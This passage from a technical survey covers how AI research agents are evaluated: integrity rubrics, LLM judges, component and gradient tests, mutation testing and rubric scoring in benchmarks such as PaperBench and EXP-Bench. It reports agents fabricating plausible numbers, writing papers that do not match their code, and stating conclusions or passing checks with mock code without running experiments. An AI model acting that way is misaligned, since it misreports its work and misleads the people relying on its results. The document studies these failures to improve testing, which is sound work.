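Lee and colleagues told their agents that every number must trace to a log entry. Six of the nine agents still failed every time, so stating the rule is not enough. It may have helped the other three, but no agent attempted the tasks without the rule, so the study can't separate the rule's effect from that of a better model. The AutoResearchEval prompt also prohibited fabricating plausible-looking numbers and required agents to say what they had tested and what they had left out.

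#### Different judges

In AutoResearchEval, an automatic check normally sent the judge's analysis back unless it listed at least 28 problems, including ten about how the agent had carried out the experiment. Runs with little to analyse had lower minimums. Each problem needed evidence, so the judge couldn't just make them up. But if an agent's work improved, the judge would have to fill its quota with smaller faults, and many of these would still count towards the same patterns. This probably raises the rates and makes good and bad agents look more alike. Fei and colleagues do not report how well the judge agreed with the experts on individual patterns, so it's hard to say how large the effect is.

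The judge in the later study answered a fixed list of questions and could pass a submission on all of them, which makes it better at distinguishing between agents.

#### GPT-6 Astra as its own judge

A model that grades its own work may favour a familiar style or miss the mistakes it made while writing. Lee and colleagues checked their grading against the opinions of scientists, but only on submissions by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scientists judged whether a paper met its aim, what its weaknesses were and how good the science was. They were not asked to compare the paper with its code or logs, so the check provides little evidence about whether the integrity verdicts are accurate, and none about the verdicts on GPT-6 Astra.

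They also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 of the submissions as a second judge, but they report only how consistent each judge was with itself. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict in all four gradings for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. A consistent judge can still be biased, so the scores that Claude Opus 5.5 gave each agent would be a more useful comparison.

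Self-preference could explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead, including its perfect record on matching paper and code. It is a poor explanation for the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, since a different company made the judge.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the newest models make fewer of these errors. Fei and colleagues had good grounds for pessimism about the models they tested, but later results make it doubtful that their pessimism applies to newer ones. GPT-6 Astra's performance remains uncertain until a different judge grades its submissions.

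### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

Code departs from the stated method in 72.1% of the runs in AutoResearchEval, and 90 of the 135 later submissions, or 66.7%, have a mismatch between paper and code. Adding the counts would give 667 out of 935, or 71.3%, but the similarity of the two figures doesn't by itself justify combining the studies.

This number mostly reflects AutoResearchEval, which supplies 800 of the 935 cases, and it doesn't describe any real agent. The 66.7% is an average across agents that range from no mismatches to 15 out of 15, so it depends on which agents took part. Adding another agent with GPT-6 Astra's record would lower it to 60%.

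The two studies measure these errors differently, as their results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. Its code departed from the method in 63 of 100 runs in AutoResearchEval, but its paper and code failed to match in all 15 of its later submissions in the other study. The model was the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, the harness and the grading.

The studies count different things. In AutoResearchEval, a run counts if the judge's open-ended search for problems finds at least one established instance of a pattern. In the later study, a submission counts if it fails a requirement written beforehand. Both count all qualifying cases equally, regardless of severity. An agent can fail the integrity rubric for inventing an experiment or for getting one easily corrected number wrong in its paper.

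What counts as a departure also depends on the task. The agents in AutoResearchEval chose their own methods, so the judge could only compare their code with what they had proposed or reported. Changing the plan halfway through is normal in open-ended research, and it becomes an error only if the report still describes the old plan. In the later study, the scientists had fixed parts of the method, so an agent could break the specification even if it reported accurately what it did. The grading criteria for the scientists' directions treat such violations separately from integrity, and 120 of the 135 submissions failed at least one requirement about the method or protocol. This figure may be more useful to someone who gives an agent a written method.

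Baselines have the same problem. In AutoResearchEval, the judge decided whether a stronger baseline was missing, while the later tasks specified which baseline results the agent had to reproduce.

Time limits differ as well. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed budgets may have caused some failures, such as stopping early. But unlimited time doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues compared submissions by the same agent, they found almost no association on average between how long a run took and the share of integrity requirements it met (−0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18). Harder tasks may take longer and also go worse, which could hide a benefit of extra time.

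Neither study gives a separate rate for machine-learning experiments. Some of the tasks involve training neural networks, but others involve simulating plasmas or analysing historical texts. To find out how often an agent gets a training script wrong, a researcher would have to look at the individual runs, which both groups have released.

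## Testing components and intermediate values

Component tests run one part of a program on an input so small or simple that the tester knows the correct output. They are useful because a training script with a missing step can still produce a believable accuracy, while a wrong penalty function is much less likely to return the right penalty for two known weights. Most component tests take seconds or minutes, so an agent can run them before spending days of computing time on the full experiment.

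### Small inputs with known answers

A unit test runs one function on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. In the penalty experiment, suppose the network has only two weights, 3 and 4, and the classification loss on a batch is 0.70. The penalty is 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25, so the total loss must be 0.95. If the code uses the norm of the weights, √(3² + 4²) = 5, without squaring it, the penalty is 0.05 and the total is 0.75.

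The mistakes a test can reveal depend on its input. With weights of 0 and 1, the sum of squares, the norm and the sum of absolute values all equal 1, so a test would pass whichever one the code used.

The expected value in a test should come from the specification. If the agent runs its own function and copies the output into the test, the test shows only that the function hasn't changed since. Anyone with the formula can work out 0.95 by hand, preferably before the agent has written the code. Even then, the test covers only this function on this input, and the training script might never call the function.

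The loss can also be correct while PyTorch leaves the penalty out of the gradient, for instance because of a `.detach()` call like the one in the Dreamer project. The loss is still 0.95, but the penalty's gradient is (0, 0) instead of (0.06, 0.08).

A gradient check exposes this by moving each weight slightly in both directions and measuring how the loss changes:

$$\frac{L(w_j + \varepsilon) - L(w_j - \varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}$$

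The result should agree with the library's gradient. For the weight of 3 and a step $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the penalty contributes 0.01 × (3.01² − 2.99²) / 0.02 = 0.06. If the library's gradient omits the penalty, it will be too small by 0.06. The check needs 64-bit numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, a loss near 0.95 can change only in jumps of about 0.00000006, so a very small $\varepsilon$ would produce mostly rounding error.

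A gradient check compares the code's gradient with changes in the code's own loss, so it passes if the code differentiates the wrong formula correctly. If the code uses the unsquared norm by mistake, the gradient is (0.006, 0.008), and estimating it by changing the weights slightly gives the same values. Only the test of the loss value exposes that mistake. Some methods block a gradient on purpose, so a failed check doesn't always indicate a bug.

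### Turning a component off and on

The zero-penalty run from requirement 8 is a stricter test if it has to match the baseline's loss at every step instead of just its final accuracy. A mismatch often appears within the first few steps, but it can have a harmless cause. For example, if the new method's code draws one extra random number, every later shuffle of the data will differ. Giving the shuffling its own random number generator prevents this.

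The opposite test turns the penalty on and checks that the weights after one training step change. Comparing weights is better than comparing accuracy, which may stay the same even when the penalty works. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty should lower the weights of 3 and 4 by an extra 0.006 and 0.008. If the weights are identical with and without the penalty, it isn't connected to training.

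Testers can check whether any component has an effect by changing its settings and seeing whether the output changes. In the Stochastic-DTS project, the agent had removed the tree search, so changing the search depth would have had no effect. But an incorrectly implemented component can also change the output, so this test doesn't show that a component is correct.

The table shows what these tests would find for five faults in the penalty experiment. The first three tests use the model with two weights.

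| Fault | Total loss (should be 0.95) | Penalty's gradient (should be 0.06, 0.08) | Gradient check | Zero-penalty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm not squared | 0.75 | 0.006, 0.008 | Passes | Matches baseline |
| Penalty never added | 0.70 | 0, 0 | Passes | Matches baseline |
| Penalty cut off from the gradient | 0.95 | 0, 0 | Fails | Matches baseline |
| New method uses a larger network | 0.95 | 0.06, 0.08 | Passes | Differs |
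| Both versions use AdamW | 0.95 | 0.06, 0.08 | Passes | Matches baseline |

AdamW passes every test because the unwanted shrinkage happens in the optimiser, after the gradient is computed. A tester can detect it by giving the optimiser a zero gradient and checking whether the weights change. With PyTorch's default AdamW settings, a weight of 3 becomes 2.99997 in one step.

### Properties, small batches and data counts

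When nobody knows the exact output, the tester can still check for a property that it must have. Given 32 images, a classifier with ten categories must return 32 rows of ten probabilities, and each row must add up to one. If the code normalises the columns instead of the rows, the output has the right shape, but its rows add up to about 0.31 on average.

Other tests change something that should not affect the output and check that it doesn't. A trained classifier should make the same prediction for an image whether it processes the image alone or in a batch with 31 others. In a language model that predicts each word from the words before it, changing the last word of a sentence must not affect the predictions for earlier words. If it does, the model has access during training to the words it is supposed to predict.

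The penalty also has a property of this kind. Doubling every weight must multiply the penalty by four, from 0.25 to 1.00. If the code uses the unsquared norm, the penalty only doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10. This test doesn't require a reference implementation, but it misses many errors, including a wrong coefficient of 0.001.

Another quick test is to train on a single batch of about 16 examples until the loss is close to zero. The penalty has to be off because it would keep the loss above zero. Most networks can memorise 16 examples, so one that fails probably has a fault in its loss, gradients or optimiser. In the load-forecasting run, this test would have helped to show whether the LSTM that barely learned was broken or needed more training. Passing doesn't show that the network will work on new data or that the labels are right, since a network can memorise 16 wrong labels just as well.

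Errors in the data need their own tests. The simplest is to count the examples, categories and empty fields, and compare the counts with the specification. The number of training steps also shows whether the dataset is the right size. One pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, but only 40 if the agent has cut the dataset to a tenth. In the jailbreak project, the agent at first loaded only part of HarmBench, and counting the prompts that came with a context would have exposed the error.

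To look for overlap between training and test data, a script can compute a short fingerprint of each example, called a hash, and search for hashes that occur in both sets. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test images are also in the training set, and a network that is right on 91.2% of the other images gets all 500 right. The overlap raises its measured accuracy to 91.6%, an increase about half as large as the 0.8-point gain in the penalty example. Hashes find only exact copies, not resized images or two scans of the same patient, so the tester also needs to check where each example came from.

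### Comparing with a trusted implementation, layer by layer

If a trusted implementation exists, the tester can compare its intermediate values, as well as its results, with those of the program being tested. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates this comparison for programs that spread the training of one model over many GPUs. It uses a single-GPU version of a smaller model as the reference, because that version is simpler and less likely to contain mistakes.

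They show why comparing loss curves is a poor substitute. In one training run with a bug, the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct run by 3%. TTrace needs only one training step from each program. It works as follows:

1. It runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as small as a rounding error. How far each layer's values move sets the tolerance for that layer.
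2. It gives both programs the same starting weights and the same data, runs one training step, and records what goes into and comes out of each layer, including the gradients.
3. It computes the relative difference between each pair of recorded arrays and flags those above the tolerance.
4. It overwrites the input of every layer with the same values in both programs and compares again.

The relative difference between the reference's array $A$ and the other program's array $B$ is

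$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Testing each layer on correct inputs is necessary because an error in one layer spreads to the layers after it. In one example, the first layer looked up the wrong entries for some words, and almost every later value was then wrong. Once all layers received correct inputs, only the faulty layer still produced wrong values.

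Jiang and colleagues used TTrace to detect 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. Using it there takes fewer than ten lines of new code, plus notes on how the model is divided among the GPUs. Applying it to an agent's reimplementation would take more work, because TTrace matches layers by name and an agent may choose different names. TTrace also supplies its own data, so it can't find faults in the agent's data loading or evaluation code.

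#### Finding the first difference

A training step fetches a batch, computes the network's outputs, the loss and the gradients, and then updates the weights. Comparing two programs' values in this order narrows down the fault, because the first value that differs usually comes from the part that is wrong.

| First value to differ | Step | Possible fault in the penalty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1 | The agent shuffles or selects the images differently |
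| Network outputs | 1 | One version has a larger network |
| Loss | 1 | The penalty is missing |
| Gradients | 1 | The penalty is cut off from the gradient |
| Updated weights | 1 | The optimiser is AdamW |
| Loss | 391 | The code divides by the wrong batch size |

The fault in the last row appears late because 50,000 images fill 390 batches of 128 and leave 80 for the last batch. Code that always divides the summed loss by 128 gives the right value for the full batches but a value 37.5% too low for the last batch.

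Even two correct programs drift apart over a long run, because training can amplify tiny rounding differences, so a mismatch at step 5,000 may not indicate a fault. The tester therefore saves the reference's weights and optimiser state at regular intervals, loads them into both programs, and compares a single step. If a fault persists once it begins, such as a learning rate that stops following its schedule, the tester can find the first bad step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. This takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 steps, as long as the reference's state is available for each step tested.

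#### Tolerances for hardware and random numbers

A single fixed tolerance doesn't work well, because number formats differ in precision and rounding errors build up from layer to layer, so later layers need a looser tolerance. Rounding to BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, can change a number by up to 0.4%, compared with about 0.000006% in the 32-bit format. A tolerance loose enough for BF16 would hide faults in a 32-bit calculation. This is why Jiang and colleagues measure the tolerance for each layer. When the two programs run on different hardware, running the reference on both machines shows how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

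Faulty hardware sometimes computes wrong values without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares the same arrays on a healthy and a faulty machine and measures how often and by how much they differ. The differences generally show no pattern by layer. If a mismatch disappears when the same code runs on another machine, the hardware is a likely cause.

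The same seed can produce different random numbers in different libraries, and even on a CPU and a GPU. It's safer to save the starting weights and the batches to a file and load them into both programs. You can switch off random steps for the comparison, such as dropout, which sets some of a network's values to zero during training.

Dropout needs a separate statistical test. If it should zero 10% of 10,000 values, the expected number of zeros is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A test that accepts any count from 880 to 1,120 will almost never reject correct code, but it will catch code that confuses the drop rate with the keep rate, which produces about 9,000 zeros.

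### Benchmarks that test research code by function

Several benchmarks remove functions from published research code and test whether an agent can reimplement them. This is a much smaller task than rebuilding a whole paper from scratch, as the benchmark PaperBench requires, and it makes failures easier to locate.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built the AutoExperiment benchmark from four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. They removed 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each. In each task, the agent gets the paper without its numerical results, the code with one or more functions missing, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. A task with one missing function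 has about six results to match.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Two missing, if successes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models passed almost none of the tasks. Kim and colleagues see the steep drop as a sign that agents are far from replicating papers from scratch. But much of the drop between one missing function and two would occur even if an agent had the same chance on each function and one success didn't affect the other. The last column shows the pass rate expected in that case, which is the square of the pass rate with one function missing. The actual rates with two missing are lower, so missing functions may also make each other harder to write.

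The easy version of the task, with only one function missing, is a poor test of whether an agent can follow a paper. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of these tasks when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it couldn't, a difference of one task out of 85. The surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. Without the paper, the agent failed every task when four functions were missing.

AutoExperiment uses final results as tests. These are usually weak evidence that code is correct, but they are stronger here because the rest of the code is known to work, the agent can't see the target numbers, and it has to match several of them. The 5% tolerance is still wide for some results. For an accuracy of 92.0%, it allows anything from 87.4% to 96.6%, so in the penalty experiment a function that left out the penalty would pass easily.

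Kim and colleagues also shortened some experiments to save time, for example by cutting the number of training steps. They compared the short tests with the full ones on 92 attempts, and about 96% of the attempts that passed the short tests also passed the full ones.

#### Tests of single functions

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests each function directly. The researchers took 100 algorithms from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024, moved each into its own function, and removed all randomness. To pass, the model's function must give the reference output in all ten test cases. Preparing the tasks took about 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, passing 39% of the tasks when it could search the paper and the code and run programs. It passed 7% when given only the description of the algorithm and the function's inputs and outputs.

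Many of the failures had causes besides the models' mistakes. Xiang and colleagues compared each paper with its code and found details that the paper left out or described differently, such as settings, ways of splitting the data and safeguards against dividing by zero. When they gave these details to three models, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose from 22% to 47%, while the other two gained 4 and 5 percentage points. A function can also fail because it implements the algorithm in a valid way that gives slightly different output from the reference. A failed test therefore shows that the new code and the reference differ, but someone still has to check which one departs from the paper.

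Wrong functions can also pass tests. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about three test cases for each of 28 functions and had people judge the code as well. GPT-4o's functions passed the tests on 11 tasks, but the judges considered only 7 completely correct, so at least four passed that the judges didn't consider completely correct. The judges also made mistakes, sometimes accepting unfamiliar code that looked plausible but gave wrong output. In one of the six set-ups, they rated more functions as completely correct than had passed the tests.

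All these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Newer models have done better on a different set of tasks. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used hand-written tests to evaluate agents on 82 tasks typical of a research intern. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 68.3%. Reproducing whole papers remained much harder. On *PRBench*, a collection of physics papers, the best agent, built on GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

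### Testing the tests with planted faults

When every test passes, the code may be right or the tests may be too weak. To find out, a tester can plant faults in the code and count how many make a test fail, which software engineers call mutation testing. In the penalty experiment, the tester could remove the square, detach the penalty, change 0.01 to 0.001 and swap in AdamW, one at a time, and rerun every test after each change.

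Some planted changes are not faults. Under plain gradient descent, replacing the penalty with an equivalent shrinkage of the weights leaves training the same, so a test that compares the updated weights should pass. The tester must exclude such cases before calculating a detection rate.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted faults in the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and a database to serve simulated customers. The grader is the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded. Chen wrote eight checks. Three use known answers: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must count as correct. The other five concern the grader's behaviour. For instance, grading must not change the database, and the verdict must not depend on the order in which runs are graded.

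Chen then planted seven types of fault, such as a grader that passes everything or one that ignores the database. Chen tried 21 variants of these faults on two parts of the benchmark and on an artificial test domain, for a total of 63 combinations. Of these, 57 behaved measurably differently from the correct grader. The checks detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarm on the correct grader.

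All three misses came from the same variant, a grader that hides its own crashes. The check for crashes ran only when an error was visible, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. The same thing could happen in the penalty experiment if the test of the penalty's gradient is skipped whenever the script contains no penalty. The report should therefore list skipped tests separately from passed ones.

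The detection rate applies only to the faults Chen planted. Real faults may be harder to detect, particularly if the person who writes the tests also chooses the faults. This is a larger concern when an agent tests its own work. A second person or agent could choose the faults without seeing the tests.

### Correct parts in the wrong arrangement

Chen also found a real fault in the benchmark. The grader works out the correct final state of the database by resetting it and running the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's software doesn't read the database again, so its own scores are unaffected. Chen's harness, however, graded each run separately after it had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass.

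Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 runs on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the top-scoring agent dropped to third out of four. The grader returned the right value whenever the benchmark's own software called it, so checking that value alone would not have revealed the problem.

Something similar can happen in the penalty experiment if the agent splits each batch of 256 images in half to save memory. Suppose it divides each half's summed loss by 256, adds the penalty to each result, and sums the two gradients. The penalty function is correct and summing the gradients is a standard technique, but the script now counts the penalty twice. The penalty's gradient at weights 3 and 4 is (0.12, 0.16) instead of (0.06, 0.08). The error doesn't show up in the zero-penalty run, because doubling a penalty of zero has no effect. To find it, the tester has to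 run one complete training step through the real script and compare the new weights with a hand calculation.

Parts written by different people can also rest on different assumptions. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming et al., 2026) discusses agents that combine physics programs from several groups. Two programs may each be correct but use different units, reference frames or approximations. Checking the format of data passed between them doesn't catch the mismatch, because a number in the wrong unit can have the right format.

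Menzo and colleagues propose that each program come with a machine-readable statement of what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Software would compare these statements at every handoff and mark the combination as compatible, convertible, incompatible or unresolved. No shared system of this kind exists yet for physics agents, and such a system could check only assumptions that someone had written down.

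A new method has no trusted implementation to compare it with, but the tester can still use hand calculations, properties and special cases such as the zero penalty, or try the method on artificial data with a known answer. A second agent can write its own version from the same specification. If the two versions disagree, at least one has a bug or the specification is ambiguous. Matching versions may still be wrong, because both agents may have misread the specification in the same way.

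Component tests also cover only the parts that someone chose to test. An agent could pass every test in this section and still run one seed instead of five.

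## Grading against a list of requirements

A reviewer can check a whole experiment, including steps that no component test covers, by turning the specification into a rubric and grading each requirement separately. The rubric for the penalty experiment needs only eight requirements, but one for a published paper can need hundreds, so researchers arrange long rubrics as trees.

### How PaperBench divides up a paper

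*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, without using the original code. The agent receives the paper with some clarifications from its authors, and submits its own code and a script that runs everything. The graders run this script on a fresh machine so they can distinguish results the code produces from files the agent left behind.

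The root of each tree stands for the replication of the whole paper. Below it come the main contributions, then the steps that each one needs, and so on until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and only these need grading. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves of three kinds:

- **Code development** (3,674 leaves): the source code contains a correct implementation of a step, such as a training loss that includes the penalty.
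- **Execution** (4,076 leaves): running the script carries out a step, such as training the penalised version with five seeds.
- **Result match** (566 leaves): the outputs show a particular finding, such as higher accuracy with the penalty.

A leaf scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Each node also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to its siblings and not its difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

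$$S_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of child $c$ and $w_c$ is its weight. Applying the formula from the leaves upwards gives the root's score, which is the score for the paper.

Suppose the tree for the penalty experiment has a branch for the data and network (requirements 1 and 3), a branch for the penalty (2 and 8) and a branch for tuning, testing and seeds (4 to 7). The penalty branch has a weight of 2, the others have a weight of 1, and leaves within a branch count equally. If only the penalty is missing from the loss, its branch scores 0.5 and the total is

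$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{1 + 2 + 1} = 0.75$$

A tree also keeps branches with many leaves from dominating the score. In PaperBench's rubric for a paper on physics-informed neural networks, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are execution leaves, which would make up 92% of the score in a flat list with equal weights.

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's original authors then corrected it, often over several rounds, and the clarifications went into the notes that the agent receives. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

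### How reliable the judge is

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the code is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files and reads only the ten most relevant.

PaperBench validated its AI judge by comparing its verdict on each requirement with human grades for partial replications of five papers. It measured agreement with F1, which falls when the judge gives undeserved credit or withholds deserved credit. A judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and cost about $66 per submission. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830.

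The o3-mini judge did best on result leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code leaves, with 0.72. It is easier to see whether a table shows a finding than whether a program does what a paper describes. The judge is therefore least reliable on code leaves, which are the ones that should reveal a missing penalty. It also grades result leaves without seeing the source code, so a script that only prints 92.0 could pass a result leaf, and only the other leaves could expose it. Starace and colleagues left it to later work to test the judge on submissions designed to fool it.

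### Scores in 2025 and later

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% in a harness that kept it from stopping early. Eight people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates also attempted some of the papers, and their best attempts at three papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours.

| Who did the work | Overall | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves |
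|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agent scored 21.0% but replicated almost none of the results. Nearly all its credit came from code that looked right to the judge, though most of that code never ran successfully.

PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, that grades only the code leaves. It needs no GPU because nobody runs the code, and it cuts the grading cost to about $10. However, the judge is least reliable on these leaves. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was 0.48, so the code score is a poor guide to the full score.

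Later scores are hard to compare with these. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports up to 60.3% for an agent with access to a library of techniques and working code from related papers, but that figure covers only code leaves on five papers and uses the best of three runs on each paper. LLM Stats' *PaperBench Leaderboard* lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a second-hand figure that shows progress on the full benchmark only if the test used all three kinds of leaf and a similar judge.

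### Why 87.5% can mean nothing

Suppose the eight requirements in the penalty experiment have equal weight and the agent meets all except the second, so the loss never includes the penalty. The agent scores 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. But the experiment gives no evidence about the penalty, because both versions are now the same classifier and any difference between them comes from chance or from the choice of learning rate.

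Partial credit can make this worse. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which includes a benchmark of 150 reproduction tasks, gives half credit for a partly met requirement. If the script computes the penalty but never adds it to the loss, a lenient judge could count the requirement as partly met and raise the score to 93.75%.

Raising the weight of the penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty has a weight of 9 and each of the seven other requirements has a weight of 1, an agent that leaves out only the penalty scores 7 out of 16, or 44%, but an agent that gets only the penalty right scores 56%. A weighted average can't express that a requirement is necessary but not sufficient, because credit for one requirement can always make up for failing another.

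### Alternatives to a single average

To compare the alternatives, suppose each of the eight requirements has one code leaf and one execution leaf, and all sixteen leaves have equal weight. The cap in the table limits the total score to 25% if the agent fails either the code leaf or the execution leaf for the penalty.

| What the agent does | Average | All-or-nothing | With the cap | Code and execution scored separately |
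|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out only the penalty | 87.5% | Fail | 25% | 87.5% and 87.5% |
| Uses two seeds instead of five | 87.5% | Fail | 87.5% | 87.5% and 87.5% |
| Writes a correct script but never runs it | 50% | Fail | 25% | 100% and 0% |
| Writes and runs only requirements 1 to 4 correctly | 50% | Fail | 50% | 50% and 50% |

All-or-nothing scoring passes a submission only if it meets every requirement. This suits a result that someone will use without checking it again, but it treats three missing seeds the same as a missing penalty. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements that an agent has met, and its errors are independent, a perfect submission passes an eight-item rubric 66% of the time and a 38-item rubric only 14%. This is one reason to grade repeatedly, as Lee and colleagues did for their integrity rubric.

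Lowering the pass mark makes the judge's errors matter less, but it can also let an agent pass despite a fatal omission. With a pass mark of 90%, our agent with the missing penalty fails when the rubric has eight requirements. If the rubric had 38 equally weighted requirements, the same agent would score 97% and pass.

A cap deals with the missing penalty directly. The reviewer has to decide beforehand which requirements are essential, by asking whether the experiment could still answer the research question without them. Here the penalty, the shared network and equal tuning are essential, but five seeds are not, because two seeds would still test the penalty, though with weaker evidence.

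Starace and colleagues suggest recording which requirements depend on which others. Their trees do this only loosely, through the order of the leaves. If requirements 4 to 8 earned credit only when the loss included the penalty, the agent that left it out would get 2 out of 8, or 25%, without an arbitrary cap. PaperBench already has one such rule, which gives a submission zero on all execution and result leaves if it has no script to run it.

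Separate scores distinguish an agent that wrote correct code and never ran it from one that did half of everything, but they don't single out the missing penalty. They are most useful for finding where agents fail.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used separate scores for 93 reproduction tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The benchmark isn't a newer version of PaperBench, so its scores don't continue the earlier series. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59.1%, but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. It averaged 72.7% for building the scientific model, 69.4% for running it and 52.8% for validating the claim.

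Across ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those scored above 90% overall. On a task about a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full credit for execution but 41.9% for validation, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

#### High scores on failed runs

Two biology benchmarks compare rubric scores with an automatic check of the final answer. In *scBench-Long* (2026), only 125 of 1,068 runs passed the check, but all except two of the 1,068 received some rubric credit. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, only 47 passed. The rubric score alone would not have shown which runs succeeded, though partial credit may well be deserved, because a wrong final answer doesn't prove that every earlier step was wrong.

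Agreement between judges doesn't show that a rubric measures success. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) had four judges score 792 runs against a rubric. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other, but were only modestly associated with whether a run passed.

### EXP-Bench and its four scores

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, tested how far scores fall when an agent has to get every stage right. They drew 461 tasks from 51 papers presented at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, in 2024. They selected papers partly by citations and by how popular the accompanying code was, then built the tasks in several steps:

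1. A language model extracted a research question, an outline of the method and the expected outcome from the paper.
2. An agent searched the paper's code for scripts that carry out this method.
3. The software ran those scripts in a clean environment and compared the output with the paper. If they failed, the agent revised them or looked for others.
4. The agent turned the working scripts into a written list of implementation requirements.
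5. A person checked the finished task against the source material.

When no matching scripts existed, people checked by hand that the task reflected the paper's aim. The finished tasks contain 12,737 separately gradable requirements.

The agent being tested receives the question, the outline and the code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes per task. A monitor first reads the logs for signs that the agent opened the paper, switched to another version of the code or used made-up data. The agent then gets four scores:

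- **Design:** the share of design requirements met, covering what to vary, what to hold constant and which procedure to follow.
- **Implementation:** the share of required components that the code contains.
- **Execution:** whether the code runs in a clean environment and produces the expected outputs.
- **Conclusion:** whether the agent's answer agrees with the reference answer.

The table shows the averages for five models in the same harness, OpenHands.

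| Model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All but execution fully correct | All four fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
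| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Kon and colleagues tested execution on only some of the tasks. They tested it on 420 for o3-mini, so its 0.5% rate of complete success amounts to about two tasks.

They also added the conditions one at a time and averaged the scores of all agents on the tasks with an execution test. The average was 20.6% with only the monitor's check, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when the implementation also had to be correct, and 0.2% when the code also had to run.

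Some of this fall is expected, because meeting several conditions at once is harder than meeting one. But agents could also earn credit on the separate scores for unsupported work. Agents in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, and these answers could still score well on design and implementation. An agent could state the right conclusion without valid evidence, and mock code could pass the execution test.

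The 0.2% figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had less than an hour per task. It may also be too low for those models, because the requirements come from one set of scripts and a different valid implementation could fail some of them.

#### What went wrong in the runs

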